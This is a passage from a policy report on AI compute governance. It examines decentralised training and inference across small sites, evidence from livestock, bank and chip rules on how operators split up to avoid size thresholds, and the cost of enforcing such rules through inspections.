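That finding is now more than a year old, and the lag for personal machines may have grown. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts that in roughly 18 months, one RTX 5090 will run a model as good as GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4. A gaming computer would then match GPT-5.4 more than 18 months after that model's release in March 2026. This is one practitioner's forecast, but it suggests that regulators should not assume the 2025 lag still holds.

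Speed matters as well as memory, especially if models keep improving by using more computation for each request. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that open-weight models would become somewhat less important if the computing used for inference after release grows rapidly. Anyone could still download the model, but an owner with one GPU might wait hours for a result that a data centre could produce in minutes.

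The hobbyist newsletter *The Hardware Stood Still* says personal machines have at most 128 gigabytes of memory and predicts that this limit will last until at least the end of 2026. Kimi K3's parameters alone would fill the memory of eleven such machines. Some enthusiasts have started linking several machines together to run models too big for one.

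## What many small sites can do together

Exempting small sites does little to weaken regulation if those sites, working together, still can't match a large one. So far, they mostly can't for training. Projects that pool machines over the internet have used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known training run. Inference is different because most of it consists of separate jobs that can be divided among many sites.

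### One owner or many

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways for distant sites to train a model together, both of which rely on the same methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates all the sites. In decentralised training, a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates them, so a regulator has no single organisation to question.

The largest developers already train models across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

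Distributed training can also make very large runs more reliable. If each chip fails once a year, a run on 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds, and in ordinary training one failure can stall the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) divides a run's chips into groups that keep training when another group fails. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, 16 such groups spent 86% of the time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single group. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

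### Training over slow links

A home internet connection is far too slow for training copies of a model at different sites if the copies must exchange their adjustments after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that each exchange would take about eight days for a model with 671 billion parameters and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

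Engineers reduce the traffic by letting each copy train alone for many steps before it sends the others its overall change. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 5,000 years of sending falls to about ten years. Each site can also send only its largest changes, rounded to fewer digits, and save the rest for a later round.

Copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, so combining them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 5,000 small sites would need about five times as many operations as one large site to produce an equally good model, but nobody has tested it with close to that many sites.

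### What these projects have trained

The largest decentralised training run when its results appeared in March 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, about the capacity of one small site, could join, and up to 20 participants contributed at a time. Each trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging compressed changes to the model over an ordinary internet connection, so the machines were computing about 94.5% of the time.

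The size of a run follows from a standard approximation. A token is a word or part of a word, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The table compares this with other runs. Epoch AI estimated the total for Grok 4, which it calls the largest known run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open project on donated GPUs. The project's model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token, so the calculation uses that number.

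| Training run | Source of the hardware | Approximate FLOP | Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | One company | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times as large |
| Marin (planned total) | Donated GPUs | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | One quarter |
| Covenant-72B | At least 70 participants | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/21 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 servers at once | 6 × 10²² | 1/170 |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² | 1/390 |
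| Orion-100B (stopped early) | 48 rented GPUs | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 1/15,000 |

A single large site can still do far more computing than the small sites that together trained Covenant-72B. Lee (2025) estimated that the largest data center in December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month. At that rate, and using Patel and Nishball's figure for GPT-4's training compute, it could have repeated all of Covenant-72B's training in under 50 minutes.

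Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which dates from 2023. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' data and training methods differed. According to the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but it might seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

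A regulator investigating the project would have had companies to contact, but wouldn't have found a reliable count of participants. Participants registered on a blockchain under identifiers that can change hands, so Lidin and colleagues know only that at least 70 took part. However, the company Covenant AI organised the run and published the model, and participants exchanged their changes through Cloudflare R2, a commercial storage service. Kryś and colleagues observed in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, and the Covenant-72B run wasn't either.

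### Splitting a model too big for one machine

In Covenant-72B every participant held the whole model, so a model trained this way can be no larger than each site's memory allows. Patel and Nishball's figures imply that training takes about six bytes of memory per parameter. A site with twenty H100s has 1.6 terabytes, enough to train a model of roughly 270 billion parameters. The same site could run a model of up to 3.2 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, before allowing for working data.

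Some projects therefore divide the model itself. Each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to a machine with the next few, so no machine needs room for the whole model. But data must then cross the internet continually during training.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports training the 8.6-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B this way in 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the run still achieved 63% of the efficiency of a centralised system using H100s. No participant ever had the complete model. A service run by the organisers admitted newcomers and assigned them to layers, so this project also had a central point of control.

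Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a much larger model, with 100 billion parameters, divided among single GPUs in five American data centres. It trained at about 65% of the speed of machines in one place. His company, Macrocosmos, stopped the training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At 9,000 tokens per second, the network would need almost four years to process the 1.1 trillion tokens that Covenant-72B was trained on. Orion-100B therefore shows that the method works at this size, but not that a small network can complete a full training run.

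### How far decentralised training could grow

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for frontier runs. If successors to Covenant-72B kept up that pace, they would pass the European threshold around spring 2027 and the American ones around the end of that year. Two later runs, Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B, used less compute than Covenant-72B, but they were tests of a harder method.

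To judge whether such growth could last, Epoch AI looked at how much hardware other networks had gathered. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer computing project for medical research, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but were unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

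Folding@home and Bitcoin are both loose comparisons. Kryś and colleagues point out that Folding@home's work was very different from AI training, so its operations do not translate directly into training operations. Bitcoin miners bought their machines because the network pays them. Covenant-72B also rewarded participants, but a project would have to pay far more to attract equipment on Bitcoin's scale.

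In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that unregistered small sites could together exceed existing compute thresholds, though at a much higher cost than one large site. The result strengthens the case for a chip registry that covers small purchases. It does not suggest that ordinary small operators, such as law firms, would pool their compute in this way, because they have no use for a frontier training run.

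The gap may also matter less than a factor of 1,000 suggests. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had pushed the frontier forward. If one of them took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Covenant-72B used about a hundredth as much, and a network the size of Folding@home would be within a factor of three of that model's compute.

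*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. A reply noted that Anthropic's statement does not rule out its very largest models having used more. McCandlish also attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms and believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. Small projects with the same compute would therefore get a weaker model until they learned similar methods. That gives them a reason to copy the methods, and a threshold based on compute alone would not account for the improvement.

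### Improving a model that already exists

Small sites can contribute more easily to the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's attempts at a problem is inference, so scattered machines can run the attempts independently and send back the results. They can even use a version of the model that is a few updates old.

In 2025, the start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 decentralised machines to train INTELLECT-2 through reinforcement learning. It started from an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and the machines making attempts at tasks used four times as much compute as those adjusting the model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the original model, but they could not tell whether the cause was decentralisation or a wider problem with reinforcement learning. The project therefore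 shows that small sites can supply the compute, but is poor evidence that they can improve a model.

### What divides easily in inference

Different sites can handle separate requests, so their capacity adds up. Splitting the work on a single answer between sites is much harder, because the data must pass through every layer of the model to produce each token, and the next token can't begin until the previous one is finished.

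Suppose four sites each hold a quarter of a model, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel from one site to the next. Each token requires four trips, including the return to the first site, so a 1,000-token answer involves 200 seconds of transit. The sites could work on many answers at once to keep their chips busy, but each customer would still wait more than three minutes. In practice, a site has to hold the whole model in its own memory to respond quickly.

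Memory also gives large sites an advantage when the model does fit at a small one. Kimi K3, for example, takes up 1.4 of the 1.6 terabytes of memory at a site with twenty H100s. That leaves 0.2 terabytes for everything else the site must hold in memory, including the text each AI agent is working on. Across 5,000 such sites, the leftover memory totals 1,000 terabytes.

A single site with the same 100,000 chips could instead spread each copy of the model over 100 of them. It would need only 1,000 copies, which would fill 1,400 of its 8,000 terabytes and leave 6,600 free. With 6.6 times as much room for working data, it could keep many more agents active at once. The difference is much smaller for smaller models.

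A count of H100-equivalents measures only arithmetic. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, announced in *Our latest work*, also accounts for memory and communication between chips. To compare what small and large sites can do at inference, a regulator would need a measure like this.

### How much extra inference buys

An operator can spend more inference on one problem by trying it repeatedly. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

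1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 20 independent attempts have a 2% chance of solving it, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem may do so every time. Separate sites can divide the attempts between them without a fast link. But the operator must be able to recognise the right answer, so extra inference helps most where a computer can check the result, as it can with a formal proof or a piece of software.

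Some dangerous tasks need very little compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Cruz puts the price of renting a server with eight B200s at roughly $50 an hour, so $1,000 would pay for about 20 hours. This rough comparison suggests that a small site could do such work alone in days.

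Larger projects also divide well among many sites. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how Prime Intellect used more than 2,000 agents to rewrite its coding tool over two weeks. The agents ran on GLM 5.3 and processed more than 200 billion tokens. Split among 5,000 sites, that would be about 33 tokens per second per site, a light load for a server with enough memory for the model. A recording of much of the work shows 2,209 agents exchanging 16,758 messages, fewer than eight per agent. Ordinary internet connections could easily carry this traffic.

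In this case, however, all the inference came from Prime Intellect's own service, so one provider could see the whole project. Neither example compares the same model with more and less inference, so we can't tell how much worse the results would have been with half as much.

### What kind of scale solved Navier–Stokes

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent.

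Small sites could supply all of those agent-hours. If each site could run 50 suitable agents, 200 sites could do it in the same 88 hours. One site would take about two years, assuming the work could be stretched out that way. Agents that depend on one another's discoveries would lose time if they worked in smaller groups, but they could share those discoveries as text.

Small sites could also run many agents in total. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist, if they run on cheap models. If small sites held 1% of the world's compute and ran 1% of those agents, they would have nearly 20 million, about 2,000 times as many as OpenAI used. Cheap models might not be able to do the same mathematics, however many were used.

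Lack of access to a good enough model therefore limits small operators more than the size of their sites does. OpenAI did not publish the parameters of the model it used, so nobody else could run those agents on their own machines. If open-weight models keep trailing the best closed ones by less than a year, this limit will not last long for any particular task.

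## Whether size limits make operators stay small or split up

Because inference divides easily among sites, a rule that applies only above a certain size may lead operators to stay below that size. They could buy fewer chips than they wanted, or spread the same number across more sites or companies. The best evidence on how often businesses do this comes from US livestock farms, which face stricter pollution rules above a set number of animals. The government takes a census of farms every five years, so researchers can compare farm sizes before and after a rule changes.

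### The 2,500-hog line

The Clean Water Act has treated large livestock operations as point sources since the 1970s, but a farm that expected to spill manure only in a major storm did not have to apply for a permit. In 2003 EPA required every operation above a size threshold to apply, which was 2,500 animals for pigs weighing 55 pounds or more. Farms above the threshold also had to spread no more manure than their crops could absorb, which could mean renting more land or trucking manure away.

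A farmer's costs therefore jumped at the 2,500th pig. Suppose the new duties cost $10,000 a year and each extra pig earns $10 a year. Growing from 2,499 pigs to 3,000 would bring in only about $5,000 a year, so the farmer would do better to stay at 2,499. Growing past the limit would be worthwhile only for a farm that could reach about 3,500 pigs. Staying small is legal, and it should leave unusually many farms just below 2,500 pigs and unusually few just above.

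Sneeringer and Key found this pattern in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011). Their 2010 draft, *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, describes the method. They sorted farms that only fatten pigs for market into classes 100 pigs wide, fitted a smooth curve to the distribution, and compared the number of farms with 2,400 to 2,499 pigs with the number the curve predicted. A standard barn holds 1,200 pigs, so a farm with two full barns has 2,400 whatever the law requires. To allow for this, they checked how many farms also clustered at 1,200 and 3,600, where this limit gave farms no reason to stop.

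The surplus of farms below the line gives an avoidance rate:

avoidance rate = surplus farms just below the line ÷ (surplus farms + farms with 2,500 to 5,000 pigs)

*Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff* (2012), a summary written for the Department of Agriculture, reports that farm sizes varied smoothly across the cutoff of 2,500 animals in 2002. By 2007 there was a sharp break at the cutoff, and about 8% of the nearby farms that the rule might have covered had stayed below it. In some states the rate reached 23%.

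New farms avoided the rule more often, at a rate of 10.5% compared with 7.7% overall, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012). This is probably because farmers who have not yet built can still choose a size. *Going Half Hog* also notes that Sneeringer and Key could not tell which regulation farmers were avoiding, since each state applies the federal rules in its own way.

About 92% of the farms near the size limit did not avoid the rule by staying small, but that doesn't prove it was cheap to follow. In Sneeringer and Key's model, farmers weigh the cost of complying against the likely fine for ignoring the rule, so those who expect no inspections have no reason to stay small.

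### What happened to Iowa's rivers

In the working paper *Sized-based Regulation and Environmental Quality* (2024), revised as *Size-based regulation and water quality* (2025), Chen, Lade and colleagues examined whether the 2003 rule made rivers cleaner. They matched records of Iowa hog farms with readings from downstream water monitors between 2000 and 2012, according to Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025).

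Ammonia fell by 6–8% downstream of the large farms, with the biggest reductions in rainy months. The working paper also found a modest improvement in dissolved oxygen, which fish need, but the published version found little or no evidence of one. Pollution increased downstream of mid-sized farms, which the rule exempted. Because these farms had multiplied, the rule's overall effect on water quality was not statistically different from zero.

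Chen told Ohio State University that the rule had "incentivized many smaller and mid-sized operations to enter the industry". That is a much larger response than an 8% avoidance rate suggests, but Sneeringer and Key counted only the surplus of farms just below the size limit, while Chen and colleagues studied water downstream of mid-sized farms in general. Some of those farms might have opened without the rule. The overall result of Chen and colleagues is also consistent with a small improvement or a small deterioration in water quality.

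Iowa still has many farms just below the limit. The New Lede's *Iowa livestock boom outpaces oversight as manure pollution grows, analysis finds* (2026) describes a map in which the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, identified 3,276 operations with 950 to 999 "animal units". The limit of 2,500 hogs equals 1,000 units, and two standard barns hold 2,400 hogs, or 960 units, so many of these operations may be ordinary two-barn farms. Iowa has issued federal permits to only about 4% of its large operations, which is another reason to doubt that the permit alone keeps farms small.

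The limit has not stopped farms from growing either. The number of farms above it rose from 3,936 in 2019 to 4,444 in 2025, and those farms produce 60% of the state's manure. So a size limit can cover most of an activity even when many operators stay just below it.

### Factories, bank deposits and chips

Factories respond to size limits too. The Clean Air Act sets stricter requirements for a plant that could emit 100 tons or more of a pollutant a year, or as little as 10 tons in the most polluted areas. In *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) examined permits for 46,348 facilities and found many clustered just below the limits. From a model, they estimate that a plant will exceed 100 tons only if it would otherwise emit at least 124. But a plant can stay below the limit by fitting cleaner equipment or accepting a cap on its hours, so avoiding the stricter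 requirements may also reduce pollution.

Bank customers can avoid a limit more easily, by making several visits. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a transaction to evade the report, which lawyers call structuring. In the best-known case, Waldemar Ratzlaf tried to pay a $160,000 casino debt by buying cheques for less than $10,000 each at several nearby banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that a defendant knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it.

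Even with that safeguard, officials pursued many people who had done little wrong. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed 278 structuring investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them. Congress later restricted seizures in such cases.

A chip designer can avoid a limit for all its customers at once. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the A100 and H100 in AI arithmetic but had links of only 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

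A year later, the government dropped the condition about links and set new limits, one of which began at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's, but with more and faster memory. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory to produce each token, so memory speed often determines how fast the model can answer. The H20 could therefore run some trained models about as quickly as an H100. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant licences.

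### Adding the parts together

Laws usually deal with splitting by counting the parts as one operation. Federal rules treat two livestock operations as a single farm if they have the same owner and either adjoin each other or share a system for disposing of waste. A regulator can prove this with little more than ownership records and a map. But neighbouring farms with different owners count separately, so a farmer might put the second barn in a relative's name.

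The Clean Air Act counts industrial sites as one source if they are under common control, belong to the same industry and are "contiguous or adjacent". Common control can cover a company that runs a site without owning it. Summit Petroleum had a gas-processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells that supplied it, scattered over 43 square miles. EPA counted them as one source because they worked together, but in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that "adjacent" refers only to physical distance. Under that reading, AI sites in different cities would count separately even if one company ran them all from the same control room.

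Some laws already apply similar rules to data centres. Compute Law Blog's *Florida SB 484 large load tariffs for AI data centers* describes a 2026 law for customers that draw at least 50 megawatts at one location, counting all tenants there together. The text published by the Florida Senate also forbids customers from splitting the load at one location into smaller connections to avoid the rule. Three separate 45-megawatt sites would still be exempt, even if one company owned them all. Measuring each site separately makes some sense in a law about the cost of supplying electricity to a site, but it would be a poor way to track a company's total compute.

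A Dutch case shows that counting sites together doesn't stop operators from avoiding a size limit if the limit measures the wrong thing. In 2022 the Netherlands banned new "hyperscale" data centres in most of the country, defined as sites with both more than 10 hectares of built area and a power connection of at least 70 megawatts. CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed* notes that the first version of the ban counted buildings as one site if they worked together. Techzine's *Google to construct two Dutch data centers despite national ban* reported that Google would keep two sites below 10 hectares to avoid the ban.

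Microsoft plans to rent three 85-metre towers in Amsterdam, with a combined connection of 99 megawatts. DutchNews.nl's *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026) reports that the province said "three separate data centres" did not meet the criteria. Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam* reports that the province later accepted that they could be considered one. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the housing minister said the division made no difference. The towers together cover only 2.2 hectares, so they would escape the ban even if the developer applied today. The 2022 chip rule had the same weakness, because when a rule applies only if two conditions are met, an operator needs to avoid only one and will choose whichever is cheaper to avoid.

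### The functional equivalent test

A court can also ask whether an activity has nearly the same effect as one the law covers, as the US Supreme Court did in *County of Maui v. Hawaii Wildlife Fund* (2020). The county pumped about 4 million gallons of treated sewage a day into wells, and much of it travelled about half a mile through groundwater to the Pacific. The county argued that it needed no permit because its wells did not empty directly into the sea. Justice Breyer, writing for a 6–3 majority, observed that under this reading a polluter could avoid the permit requirement by moving a pipe back a few yards from the shore. The Court required a permit for "the functional equivalent of a direct discharge".

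Breyer listed seven factors, including how much the pollution is diluted on the way, and said that time and distance would usually matter most. A pipe that ends a few feet from the water needs a permit, but one that ends 50 miles away, with waste that takes many years to arrive, probably doesn't. Cases in between require evidence. In Maui, scientists put dye into the wells and detected it offshore 84 days later. A trial judge ruled in 2021 that the county needed a permit, nine years after environmental groups sued.

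The table compares what a regulator has to prove under each approach.

| Test | What the regulator must prove | A likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| One location (Florida) | All the load is at the same location | Open a second location |
| Common ownership (livestock) | The farms have one owner and adjoin or share a waste system | Use another owner's name |
| Common control (Clean Air Act) | One company controls the sites, which are close together and in the same industry | Spread the sites out |
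| Purpose (bank deposits) | The person knew the rule and divided the money to avoid it | Have a plausible ordinary reason |
| Functional equivalence (Maui) | The effect is nearly the same as that of an activity the law covers | Change the effect enough to create doubt |

Purpose would be especially hard to prove for AI sites. A company with a server in each branch can say it wanted faster responses, better privacy or protection against power cuts, and that may well be true. A functional test avoids having to prove purpose. It could count together sites that never exchange data, which the linked-sites test in the November export rule might miss. But it would also have to require common control, or it could treat thousands of unrelated hospitals as one operator because they had downloaded the same model.

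### What AI operators would probably do

Farmers who avoided the 2003 rule stopped just below the line and gave up no more size than they had to. AI operators would probably do the same, so the amount of splitting depends on where the line is. The owner of 100,000 H100s would need the following number of sites to escape each threshold, if regulators looked at every site separately:

| Threshold | Largest exempt site | Sites needed |
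|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110's site test | About 50,500 H100s | 2 |
| November 2026 export rule | 757 H100s | 133 |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 6,250 |

Two very large sites might cost little more to run than one. With 133 sites, the owner would need 133 power connections of about a megawatt each, as well as cooling, security and repairs at every site. It would also lose some of the large site's advantage in memory. A company would be very unlikely to split up this much just to avoid reporting its address and number of chips. It might do so if a large site required a licence it could not get, as a Chinese company might expect under the export rule. Reporting duties should therefore cause much less splitting than bans or strict licensing.

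Site limits are easier to escape for inference than for training, because splitting a training run across sites has technical drawbacks that splitting inference mostly avoids. Rather than split a run, a developer facing a training threshold can more simply stop just short of it and use more inference after release.

Avoidance could be easier for AI operators than for farmers. New farms avoided the rule more often than existing ones, and AI operators get to choose their size again every few years, when they replace their chips. Manufacturers could also sell servers designed to fall below the limit. An eight-chip DGX B200 server is above the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but a seven-chip version would have about 15.9. If Nvidia sold one, thousands of buyers who had never heard of the limit could end up just below it.

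Counting all of a company's compute together would remove the reason to split sites, although some owners would split the company instead. Regulators would then have to trace shell companies and subsidiaries, and Megaspeed's history suggests this is difficult. Still, a large company has to coordinate its sites, pay for them and supply them with models, all of which leaves evidence of common control.

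Regulators would also need data from below the size threshold to know whether operators were avoiding the rule. Sneeringer and Key could detect avoidance because the farm census included farms too small for the rule to cover. If AI operators report only when they exceed a threshold, a regulator that sees the number of large sites fall won't know whether the owners closed or divided them.

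## What enforcement costs under each approach

To enforce a rule, a regulator has to find the operators it applies to, process their reports, inspect some of them and prosecute offenders. Operators have their own costs, mainly staff time and legal advice. When computing spreads from one site to 5,000, these costs grow at very different rates. Processing 5,000 short forms is routine office work, but finding 5,000 unreported servers could take years. The number of inspections may not need to grow if every operator has enough to lose from being caught.

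### How many inspections deter cheating

An operator who cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule:

chance of inspection × penalty ≥ gain

Suppose the owner of one large site could gain $1 million a year by breaking a rule, and the penalty is $5 million. The regulator needs a 20% chance of inspecting the site each year, or one visit every five years on average.

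Now suppose 5,000 small operators share the same total gain, so each would make $200 a year. If each faces a $5 million penalty, a yearly chance of one in 25,000 is enough to deter it. Across all 5,000 sites, that comes to 0.2 inspections a year, exactly as before. The number of sites cancels out:

inspections a year = number of sites × (total gain ÷ number of sites) ÷ penalty = total gain ÷ penalty

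But few small operators could pay $5 million. If the most an operator can pay is $1,000, a larger fine deters no more than a $1,000 one. Each site then needs a 20% chance of inspection, which requires 1,000 visits a year. The table applies the formula to a total gain of $1 million in every case.

| Sites | Gain at each | Most that each can lose | Yearly chance of inspection needed | Inspections a year in total |
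|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $5 million | 20% | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | $200 | $5 million | 0.004% | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | $200 | $800,000 | 0.025% | 1.25 |
| 5,000 | $200 | $20,000 | 1% | 50 |
| 5,000 | $200 | $1,000 | 20% | 1,000 |

The $800,000 row represents an operator that owns twenty H100s and could lose its servers, so owners of hardware are easier to deter than their size suggests. Someone who rents a server for a weekend may have almost nothing to lose, but the provider has more to lose, which is a good reason to put duties on the provider.

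Courts may not allow such a heavy loss for a minor offence. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare when leaving the country. The money was lawful, and the Court held that taking all of it would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence. If courts accepted a fine of 100 times the gain, or $20,000, the regulator would need 50 inspections a year.

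### When the formula fails

The calculation assumes that operators know their chance of inspection and respond to it rationally. That is hard to believe at 0.2 inspections a year, because most of the 5,000 owners would never hear of anyone being inspected. A sensible regulator would make more visits than the formula requires, at least to make owners aware that inspections happen.

It also assumes that an inspection always uncovers a violation if there is one. An inspector can count the chips in a law firm's basement in an afternoon, but may not be able to tell what they were used for last month, especially if the owner has deleted the records. If inspectors detected misuse on only one visit in 20, the 1,000 inspections in the last row of the table would become 20,000, or four visits to every site each year. Rules about how many chips an operator owns are therefore much cheaper to enforce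 by inspection than rules about how it uses them.

The regulator must also be able to find every site. If it chooses sites to inspect from a register, more inspections won't reach operators that never registered. Officials could search for these operators using a list of suspicious addresses, but if only one address in ten had AI servers, they would have to visit 10,000 addresses to inspect 1,000 AI sites. Sales records from chip suppliers could shorten the list.

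Like liability, fines do not deter someone who wants to cause destruction or a fraudster who expects to leave the country before being fined. Against such people, an inspection helps only if it happens in time to stop the harm.

Large developers pose a different problem, because they can gain more from a violation than any likely fine. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million per violation per day, a developer that skipped a required audit for a year and saved $10 million would risk a fine of up to $365 million, so a 3% chance of being caught should be enough to deter it. But if releasing a model early were worth $1 billion, the same fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught, so the government would need the power to stop the release.

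### What the inspections would cost

The US Commerce Department's 2024 know-your-customer proposal for cloud providers values an hour of a mid-grade official's time at $102.30. If an inspection took one official 40 hours, including travel and the written report, it would cost about $4,100. At that rate, 1,000 inspections a year would cost $4.1 million and occupy about 20 full-time inspectors.

In this example, the state would spend about four times as much on inspections as the operators could gain by cheating. The inspections could still be worthwhile if the violations did more than $4.1 million of harm. If the rule only made operators file a form that nobody used, inspecting them would be a waste of money.

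Prosecution costs more per case, but a regulator that deters most operators will have few cases. Going to court to collect a $1,000 fine makes little financial sense, so officials would probably need the power to impose a fixed fine on small operators without a trial, with a right of appeal. If one company owns all 5,000 sites, enforcement is nearly the same as for a single site, because the company can pay a large fine and a violation at one branch gives inspectors a reason to check the others.

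### The official estimate for customer checks

The most detailed official figures come from that KYC proposal, which the Federal Register (2024) published in January. Each cloud provider would have needed a customer identification programme, which is a written procedure for collecting and checking customers' details. The Commerce Department estimated the total cost to industry at $270,672 to $171.7 million a year.

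The lower figure assumes the rule affects 25 firms, some of which already do the necessary work. The higher figure assumes 1,837 firms, based on the industries that resell cloud computing. The two ends of the published range also use different interest rates to spread the set-up costs over ten years. At a consistent 7%, the range is $276,633 to $171.7 million, so the higher estimate is still about 620 times the lower one.

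Most of that uncertainty concerns small firms. The Department believed that four large providers dominated the market, but had trouble counting the small ones. About 99% of the roughly 1,800 American telecommunications resellers had fewer than 500 employees, and the Department did not know how many of them sold cloud computing. It also could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because only the providers had that information.

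The two sets of assumptions give very different costs for a single firm:

| Cost to one provider | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule, once | $1,806 | $1,806 |
| Writing the programme, once | $9,440 | $9,440 |
| Checking new customers, each year | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Updating the programme, each year | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certifying compliance, each year | $1,729 | $3,617 |
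| Teaching foreign resellers the rules, once | $15,730 | $15,730 |
| Processing reports on foreign resellers and customers, each year | $4,084 | $11,000 |

The last two rows apply only to providers with foreign resellers or foreign customers to report. The low estimate assumes that a provider has 100 new accounts a year to check and updates its programme once. The high estimate assumes 1,000 accounts and three updates.

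The high total probably exaggerates the cost because it applies the larger workload to all 1,837 firms. If there are that many, most must be small, and a small reseller is unlikely to open 1,000 foreign accounts a year or rewrite its procedures three times. A more plausible mixture would be 25 large firms with the high yearly costs and 1,812 small ones with the low costs and no foreign resellers:

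25 × $93,181 + 1,812 × $10,495 ≈ $21 million a year

That is about an eighth of the official maximum, not counting set-up costs of about $11,000 for each small firm. The small firms would pay almost 90% of the yearly total.

However, even the high estimate may be too low in one respect. It allows 20 minutes for each account subject to the checks, but a provider must first find out whether each customer and its owners are American, which would take some time for domestic customers too. An owner is anyone who controls the customer or holds at least 25% of it. The largest cloud providers surely open far more than 1,000 accounts a year. The proposal had no minimum purchase, so even a free trial could require a check.

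### Why small providers pay more per customer

A provider has to update its procedures and certify them every year, however few customers it has. Under the Department's low assumptions, those two tasks cost $6,601 a year, and each new account adds about $39. The cost per account therefore falls quickly as a provider grows:

| New accounts needing checks each year | Total yearly cost | Cost per account |
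|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6,990 | $699 |
| 100 | $10,495 | $105 |
| 1,000 | $45,541 | $46 |
| 10,000 | $396,001 | $40 |

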